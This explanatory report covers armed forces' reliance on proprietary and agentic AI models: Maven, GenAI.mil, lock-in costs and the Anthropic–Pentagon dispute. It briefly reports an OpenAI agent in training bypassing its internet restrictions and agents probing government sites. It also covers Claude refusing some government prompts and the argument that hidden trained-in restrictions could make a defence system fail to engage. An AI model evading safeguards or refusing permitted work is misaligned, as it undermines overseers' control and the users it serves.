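# Military dependence on proprietary, opaque and agentic AI, and the vulnerabilities it brings

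## What are proprietary, opaque and agentic AI systems, and how do armed forces use them?

Armed forces in the United States and other NATO countries now do part of their planning, intelligence and office work with AI models that private companies build and own. A force depends on such a company when it cannot replace the company quickly enough, at an acceptable cost or with the performance that a mission requires. Most of the models are proprietary, so the force must negotiate terms of use with the developer. They are also opaque, because nobody can fully trace why a model produced a particular answer. A growing number are agentic, meaning that they query databases, run code or send messages as well as write text. Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

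### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as web pages, books and code, and that customers adapt to many tasks. The most familiar examples are language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To train a language model, the developer has it predict each next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text. An algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers later train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which changes the weights again.

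The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights, training data and methods private. Customers send requests and get answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run the model on their own machines and modify it, though the training data may still be secret.

In AI, a tool is any software that a model can trigger, such as a search engine or a database. The model produces a line of text in an agreed format that specifies the tool and its input. An ordinary program around the model reads that line, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's own input, and the model then produces its next step. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of such steps. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may alter a file directly. Few armed forces connect these parts themselves. Instead, they hire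 an integrator, a contractor such as the data company Palantir, to build a developer's model into a military system.

### Two kinds of opacity

People call these models black boxes for two separate reasons, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

Some of the opacity comes from secrecy. The developer knows what data it used, what behaviour it trained into the model, and how the model performed in internal tests, but it does not tell the customer everything. A contract, a law or an inspection could give the customer more of this information.

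The rest of the opacity exists because even developers do not fully understand their models. The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to recognisable concepts and have followed some short chains of computation, but nobody can give a full account of how a large model arrives at its outputs. When a model is asked for its reasons, its explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Even if the Pentagon bought a developer and read all its files, it would still lack a full account. Open weights give outsiders more to study but do not provide one either.

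### One request, layer by layer

The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that US staff use to combine surveillance data, choose targets and plan strikes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the system's parts in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Suppose an intelligence analyst types a question into Maven about which groups of vehicles near a port have moved since yesterday. The map and menus are Palantir's software, while the data comes from the military's own feeds and others it can access. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Separate computer-vision models have already scanned the imagery and drawn boxes around likely vehicles.

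The question then goes to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer through which Maven uses language models. Software of this type typically expands the user's question into a much longer input by adding standing instructions and records that seem relevant, such as the vehicle detections. The language model, which runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centre, outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, Palantir's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The answer appears beside the map, and the analyst has to judge it.

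For most of the time that Maven has used language models, it used Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on Maven users' reactions to newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok.

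| Layer | Part in the request | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User and data | Asks the question, supplies the records, judges the answer | The armed force |
| Integrator's software | Assembles the input, runs tools, displays the result | Palantir, under licence |
| Model | Turns the input into an answer or a tool call | The developer, which sets the weights |
| Cloud | Houses and connects the servers | A cloud company, under government security rules |
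| Chips | Do the arithmetic | The chip designer and its manufacturers |

The lower layers get less public attention, but the Pentagon included suppliers of these layers when it announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to bring seven companies onto its classified networks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon Web Services alongside model developers.

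The Pentagon chooses to rent much of this software. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, introduced Maven in a public demonstration as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". He later explained that the department pays for a licence and leaves development to the vendor, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

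### Why a classified copy is different

Anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude over the internet sends text to machines that the developer runs or rents. The developer can replace the model overnight, add filters around it, watch for misuse and close accounts.

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside it, in a data centre that the government has cleared. The developer would not ordinarily see the requests, and each update it makes has to go through the government's security process before it can be installed. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but it runs without the developer's outside monitoring unless somebody builds an equivalent inside the network. How much access a developer keeps in practice depends on the contract and the installation, and those details are rarely public.

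The isolation also narrows the choice of models. Palantir lets customers on its commercial platform pick from a catalogue of models, but CSIS found that Maven's classified setting severely limits what is available. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on such networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Michael said in 2026 that he could not easily switch on alternatives, because the protective systems on those networks take a lot of work to integrate.

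The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, with a middle tier between the public internet and the classified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. The classified networks in the May agreements are Levels 6 and 7. A soldier who drafts a memo at Level 5 and an analyst who plans a strike in Maven may both use a ChatGPT model, but they work with separate installations under different rules.

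### GenAI.mil

The soldier writing the memo is probably using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial AI models. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). ChatGPT and Grok became available there on 31 August 2026, and all three operate at Level 5.

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put the number at over 1.3 million at the start of May, and Michael put it at 1.5 million in June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million by the beginning of July. The potential user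 base is about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors.

Those totals seem mostly to count everyone who has ever used the portal, including people who tried it once. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the most recent figure on 24 September, and it is more informative because it covers a single week. All of these figures come from the Pentagon, which has been pushing its staff to use the portal. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, as saying that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He also doubted that there would be hard metrics for the efficiency gains. The user counts are therefore decent evidence that staff use the portal habitually, but weak evidence that it benefits their work.

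### Agents that staff build themselves

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to the portal. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a way to build custom agents for unclassified work. Users describe the agent they want in plain language and the software builds it. The Department of War's notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, said the agents could carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be passed from one team to another. Its examples were office work, such as after-action reports and apps for analysing financial data.

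Pentagon workers were building AI agents much faster than they were finding regular uses for them. The widely repeated figure of 103,000 agents in five weeks comes from an unnamed Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Glassman gave roughly the same number on the record that month. The official also counted 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about eleven per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. There were about 180,000 sessions a week, roughly one for every seven of the portal's 1.2 million or so users at the time.

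Later counts of agents are less precise. In June, the Department of War (2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Within days or weeks, Stanley said "more than 100,000", according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

Then in September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I can't build agents." This seems to contradict other evidence, including a photograph in the same article of a Pentagon task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The official may have meant agents that work with other software, because they also complained that the portal had no API access, so other programs could not call on it, and that it could not work inside their inbox. The official was comparing it with a personal Claude subscription at home, where work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes.

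The two sides most likely mean different things by "agent". Staff can build assistants that carry out a set task inside the portal on the material they are given, but this official wanted software that can act in other systems. Uneven access to features may also contribute, since ChatGPT's version launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features to follow. In either case, 103,000 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of agents in the strict sense, because some may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions.

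Some agents seem to save considerable time. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, told a conference that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported, though that is the builder's own estimate.

Agents extend to classified work too. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that describe a Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants equipped with their organisation's information and tools.

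### Maven's spread

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to use software to pick out objects in drone and satellite footage that analysts had no time to watch. It can now also track targets, recommend weapons and pass on strike orders. Language models, added later, let staff ask questions about the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use Maven. It had about 20,000 users in spring 2025, four times as many as a year before, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. CSIS suggests the number has since grown to roughly 80,000, but that is an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. Not everyone with an account relies on the system. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes a US admiral who counted 13,000 accounts at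 Central Command and 2,500 people who logged in at least a few times a week.

How those people use Maven is stronger evidence of reliance. CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. In an earlier series of exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and manpower. CSIS also says Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support that.

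In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The contract ceiling had already risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

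### The January 2026 strategy

Much of this expansion follows the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He called for an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace, including GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The unclassified text has no rule on which of those steps a person must approve.

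Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Developers normally publish usage policies that forbid customers some lawful uses. Under the new term, the law would be the only contractual limit on how the military uses a model. Anthropic refused this clause. The clause changes the contract but not the model's weights, so a model could still decline a lawful request because of how its developer trained it.

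New models were to reach users within 30 days of their public release, a target Hegseth made a primary criterion for future purchases. The target is ambitious. The Pentagon announced its GenAI.mil partnership with OpenAI in February, and ChatGPT went live there at the end of August. Stanley said in September that getting from a call for proposals to permission to operate on department networks could take 18 months. Updating an installed model should be quicker than bringing in a new supplier, but testing the update still takes time.

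Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its users and makers intend. He also told programme managers to insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help.

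## How does buying AI from a few developers become dependence?

Buying AI from private companies can make an armed force dependent on them because only a few can supply a leading model, and moving from one to another can take longer than a mission allows. Buying boots from private companies doesn't create the same dependence, because armies can change suppliers without much trouble.

### Why there are so few suppliers

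A developer spends an enormous amount on a leading language model before it earns any revenue. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, data centres to house them, a lot of electricity, and researchers who have trained large models before, of whom there are few. Even Reflection AI, a start-up and the least known of the seven companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, raised $2 billion in October 2025, The Indian Express reported.

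Training a model is a one-off cost, so the more users a developer has, the less it pays per user. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion. That is about $330 each for the roughly three million people who could use GenAI.mil, but $2 each for a developer with 500 million users. Running the model costs extra in both cases, but a military that trained its own would still pay far more per user, probably for a worse model.

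Cloud computing is also concentrated among a few suppliers. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Suppliers also depend on one another. Anthropic reached military users through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components. A military that buys from several companies may therefore still depend on one company that supplies them all.

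Spending figures don't show most of this dependence, because a supplier can receive a small share of the defence budget and still be very hard to replace. Palantir took in $903 million from defence contracts in fiscal year 2025, by Toh and Ayoub's count, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine notable AI firms had $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work in one fiscal year, less than 1 per cent of the defence budget.

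### How reliance hardens

Several of the companies in the May agreements develop their own language models, so the Pentagon has alternatives. In *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026) explain why a customer may struggle to switch to them. The group, which includes software engineers and the technology chief of a Navy engineering centre, distinguishes lock-in to a platform, data formats, a model and staff expertise.

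Platform lock-in starts with the interface, the set of commands that other software uses to send a model a request and read the result. Amazon and Microsoft each offer their own, and a program written for one needs changes before it works with the other. Agents require more changes because developers use different formats for tool calls. This work is tedious but routine. Data can be harder to move, because staff have often cleaned, labelled and stored it to suit one company's system. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of a Navy cloud system that would have to be rebuilt to run outside Microsoft's Azure.

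People also reword their prompts until a particular model gives good answers, and a different model may respond to the same prompts differently. It might omit a caveat, for example, or run a search where the old model would have asked a question first. GenAI.mil's users have built more than 100,000 agents, and after a change of model somebody has to recheck every one that still matters.

Test results do not transfer between models either. If testers find that a model misreads 2 per cent of supply reports, that rate holds only for the weights and prompts they tested. A rival model might do better or worse, and so might the next version of the same model, since its weights also differ. The model already in use therefore has an advantage because somebody has tested it.

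Users may take the longest to adjust when a military changes models. Bright and colleagues note that people learn a model's quirks and how often it makes things up, and that this trust does not carry over to a new system. Technicians can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

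The buyer can also lose the skill to judge what it buys. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed how contractors were following the department's AI principles. It found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor", Toh and Ayoub report. Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons systems. Unless a buyer can measure performance well, it can't easily tell whether a rival model is good enough to switch to.

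Lock-in is not total. Bright and colleagues describe Pentagon experiments in which a shared data layer drew on more than 50 sources and worked with every supplier's systems. Their examples are more convincing for data and cloud services than for language models, because prompts, tests and users' habits are harder to separate from the product.

### Security approval

Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its security risks and grant an "authority to operate". This protects the network, but it also shields suppliers that already have approval from competition. If approval takes 18 months, the Pentagon has to wait at least that long before it can run a newcomer's software on the network.

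Newer AI suppliers said in 2026 that the military had cut the process for getting onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to The Indian Express. But Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that summer that approval could still take two years, so models would be out of date before they reached users, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

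Both accounts may be right. The Pentagon was in a hurry to replace Claude, so it had good reason to process a few AI companies ahead of ordinary software. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT needed "months of security testing" even for unclassified work. Three months is probably how long the process can take for a favoured supplier, though the evidence for that figure comes from the suppliers themselves. It is also unclear whether the military saved the time by reducing delays or by doing fewer checks.

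The Pentagon is trying to use AI to speed up approval for the vendors still in the queue. It is piloting agents that do some of the compliance paperwork. On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster approval route for software vendors, and it plans to add frontier models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). If that works, rival products will be approved faster, but the Army will then also rely on frontier models to vet its software.

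### What it takes to change one model

A hypothetical headquarters uses a language model to draft supply plans. The model reads stock records, calls a route-planning program and writes options for an officer to review. The headquarters must now switch to another developer's model. The two approval times below follow the three-month and 18-month figures above, and the other durations are illustrative.

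| Work to redo | Time |
|---|---|
| Security approval of the new model | 12 weeks if fast, 78 if slow |
| Interface and tool connections | 3 weeks |
| Prompts, agents and workflows | 8 weeks |
| Tests of accuracy, safety and failure handling | 10 weeks |
| Staff retraining, with both models running side by side | 6 weeks |

These estimates assume that engineers can do the interface and prompt work on an unclassified copy while they wait for approval, but that testing has to happen on the classified network. If the new model already has approval, the job takes 3 + 8 + 10 + 6 = 27 weeks. With fast approval it takes 28, because the interface and prompt work fills 11 of the 12 weeks spent waiting. With slow approval it takes 78 + 10 + 6 = 94 weeks, or nearly 22 months.

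Faster approval therefore saves a lot of time, but it still leaves about six months of work. This remaining work also limits the value of a backup supplier. In November 2025 Hegseth told contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. If the second source is an approved model that nobody has tuned or tested for the task, the headquarters is still 27 weeks from using it normally. In an emergency, the headquarters could skip some of the testing and training and accept more errors.

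### How the supply can fail

A developer may refuse a particular use. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins recount. Maven was only a year old then, but by the time Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" in 2026, the military had built much more around Claude, so replacing it was a bigger job.

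Developers also retire old versions, partly because those versions occupy chips that newer ones could use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its programming interface in July 2025, less than five months after its release. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, after about 16 months. By contrast, aircraft manufacturers do not take back the aircraft they have sold, though spare parts for old ones can be a serious problem. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the US Air Force plans to fly it into the 2050s.

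Military purchasing takes two to five years, Bright and colleagues write, while AI development cycles take months. A developer could therefore retire a model after a programme office has chosen it but before any unit receives the system. A classified copy might still work after the model is retired, but the force might have to maintain it without the developer's fixes. Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release avoids old versions but requires repeating the tuning and testing every time.

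Even an update can break a buyer's AI systems. Pirate Wires' *how the military is using palantir* describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over an update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Its interviewees include Palantir executives and Emil Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the wider dispute, so the claim needs confirmation from someone with less at stake.

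Higher prices are a less obvious risk. A locked-in customer will rationally pay up to the cost of the alternative plus the cost of switching, and the supplier can charge accordingly. In a civilian example from Bright and colleagues, the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more. New safety measures may also make AI more expensive. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses about 20 per cent as much computing hardware as the work it monitors, and SiliconANGLE speculated that this could raise prices in the long term.

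Outages are the most familiar failure. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services' Virginia data centres disrupted websites and apps around the world for hours. Classified systems run in separate facilities, but those can fail too. A second model does not help during an outage if it runs in the same data centre as the first.

Finally, a developer may stop its own work because it no longer trusts its safety controls. In September 2026, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the announcement, read literally, could have covered customers' agents as well as OpenAI's research.

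The September pause probably did not interrupt military customers' access to OpenAI's models. When OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, it said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* had stated outright that an earlier, partial training pause in August did not affect customer-facing products. Press coverage of the September pause does not document any effect on military customers. This lack of reports is reasonable evidence that GenAI.mil kept working, since its users would likely have noticed an interruption, but it is weaker evidence about classified systems, where an interruption might never become public.

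When a developer pauses training, a force is more likely to get its next model late than to lose its current one. If the delayed model contains a security fix, the force has to keep using a model without it. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), so military planners should treat such pauses as a normal supply risk.

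### Is this privatisation again?

Amos Toh, who co-wrote the Brennan Center report, thinks the problem began long before language models. In his and Margaret Mullins's account, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons during the Second World War. From the late 1970s, the government outsourced more of its technology development and gave up its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Supporters expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. After the Cold War, however, defence companies merged into a handful of dominant firms, competition shrank, and costs did not fall.

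Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest case of the military depending on private developers. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They argue that because the military mostly rents such technology, it has limited power to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

Toh and Ayoub point to contract rules that make this dependence worse. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors to disclose certified cost data when there is too little competition to keep prices fair. Congress has raised the contract threshold for this requirement from $100,000 to $10 million, and products classed as commercial are exempt. The Pentagon has used the exemption for Maven licences, although a system that handles classified targeting data has few equivalents on the open market.

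The Pentagon also increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many normal purchasing rules and make it easier for contractors to keep intellectual property that the government paid for. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, worth up to $800 million in total, were agreements of this kind.

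The argument is strong on ownership but weaker on price. Toh and Ayoub's clearest cases of overcharging involve hardware, such as Honeywell doubling the price of a Chinook helicopter engine once the engine counted as a commercial item. This shows that a supplier can raise its price sharply when the buyer has nothing to compare it with, but it is not evidence that any AI company has overcharged.

The history of privatisation also fits some layers better than others. The government gave up weapons-building skills it once had, but it never had a leading language model. Private money funded most of the work behind ChatGPT and Claude. Maven is a much better example of privatisation, because public money funded its development.

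### The case for buying commercially

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon calls its purchasing strategy "commercial-first". One good reason for this strategy is that the military could not have hired enough analysts to watch all the footage Maven was built to sort. CSIS cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar who estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Commercial software that finds even part of what matters in this material is much better than leaving it unwatched.

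Private investors also carry much of the financial risk. If a developer's next model disappoints, its shareholders lose money and the Pentagon can buy from another company, provided it has kept the ability to switch. Companies often move faster than government programmes. The January strategy treats speed as decisive and requires officials to report deployment times every month, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

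Commercial buying can fail badly too. In 2021 Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub write that by 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army later transferred the contract to another company, Anduril.

Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money and bring in private innovation when the government does it well. They most want the government itself to build and maintain the data systems that models learn from and draw on. This is more practical than building a government ChatGPT, but still difficult. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing such a system, called MARS, to replace one from the Cold War. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Palantir, which would like to sell the agency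 a system, has filed a formal protest claiming that the agency is wasting money on unreliable results and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product.

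## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In 2026 the Pentagon removed a language model it relied on for classified work, because the developer, Anthropic, would not drop two limits on how the military could use it. Anthropic sued in two courts, won one case and lost the other. The court records are the best public evidence so far on how much control a developer keeps once the military has its own copy of a model. The removal is also evidence of how long a military takes to change models.

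### Two limits in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers that Anthropic supplies through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The relationship went well at first. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

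The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that autonomous warfare could mean Claude picking out a target, determining that it met the criteria for an attack and launching the strike by itself.

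In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth made almost the same phrase a standard term in the department's AI contracts.

The "all lawful uses" clause changes who decides how the military may use the AI. The developer can object only that a use is illegal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge that. If the use is classified, the developer might never learn of it.

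Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer is well placed to make that judgment about its own product. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI allows monitoring that "existing law was not written to address". A model might, for example, build profiles of millions of people from records that agencies already hold lawfully but that no staff could ever read through. Congress is responsible for deciding whether the government may do that, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Anthropic wanted to set by contract a rule that should be set by legislation.

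### From ultimatum to ban

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, its main negotiator, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

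The California record does not explain what worried the executive, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use before the Pentagon acted against the company. Even so, a commander who hears that a supplier has questioned one operation would want to know whether it will question the next. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, relying on a phone call to a company during combat would be a poor arrangement.

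Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first assumes that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it.

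Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In the same post he told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

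On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. On the morning of 4 March Michael, who had just written the memo behind the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying that "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defence work.

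### Moving off Claude

The 180 days ended on 1 September. By 10 September, 27 weeks after the order, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude, and Vincent reported that it was poised to move the rest by October. The illustrative headquarters in the previous section needed about as long to replace the model used for one job. The Pentagon had to replace Claude across many systems and during a war, though it could work on them in parallel.

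Officials call the move a success. It does show that the Pentagon could leave a supplier it relied on heavily, and in months rather than years. But the 90 per cent figure measures how much work has moved, not how well the new models do it. Outsiders can't check the figure because the networks are classified.

Contractors and one unnamed official gave less positive accounts. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that the ban had left "workflows thrown into disarray" and that some members had to re-engineer products with Claude inside them, though they had a commercial interest in saying so. Vincent's unnamed official complained of working much faster with a personal Claude subscription than on GenAI.mil. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GenAI.mil never offered Claude. The official was comparing a good consumer product with a restricted government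 portal, and the model may explain little of the gap. Michael's remark that he could not easily switch on alternatives is stronger evidence, since he had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

### Who controls a copy after delivery?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with a fear that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", as Michael warned in a four-page memo of 2 March. The memo is the only analysis behind the designation in the California record. Michael repeated the fear in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to the model was "not DoW's true concern".

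They had little choice, on the evidence. Two Anthropic executives had described to the court what happens after delivery, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found their account unrebutted:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems.
- It cannot see the prompts that users type. A monitoring program scores them for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block anything.
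- An installed model does not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the court believing it. But the Pentagon controlled the systems and had good reason to contradict the company, and it did not, so the account is strong evidence about Claude Gov on Pentagon networks. The Pentagon could still lose later versions or technical help if its relationship with Anthropic broke down, but Anthropic could not switch off the copy already there. Anthropic also could not enforce its usage policy on that copy. If an officer had used Claude for forbidden surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical means of noticing, and its remedy would have been a legal claim.

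The finding does not cover models that a developer runs itself. The trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also looks smaller in the California record than Anthropic's opponents suggested. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix. Still, Claude would not do some of the agency's work until Anthropic stepped in.

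The Pentagon's second argument concerns training and does not depend on remote access. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude before anyone in government sees it. Government lawyers wrote that the company could therefore build its views into the next version "preemptively and surreptitiously", and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and admits that it builds in restrictions on some tasks. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

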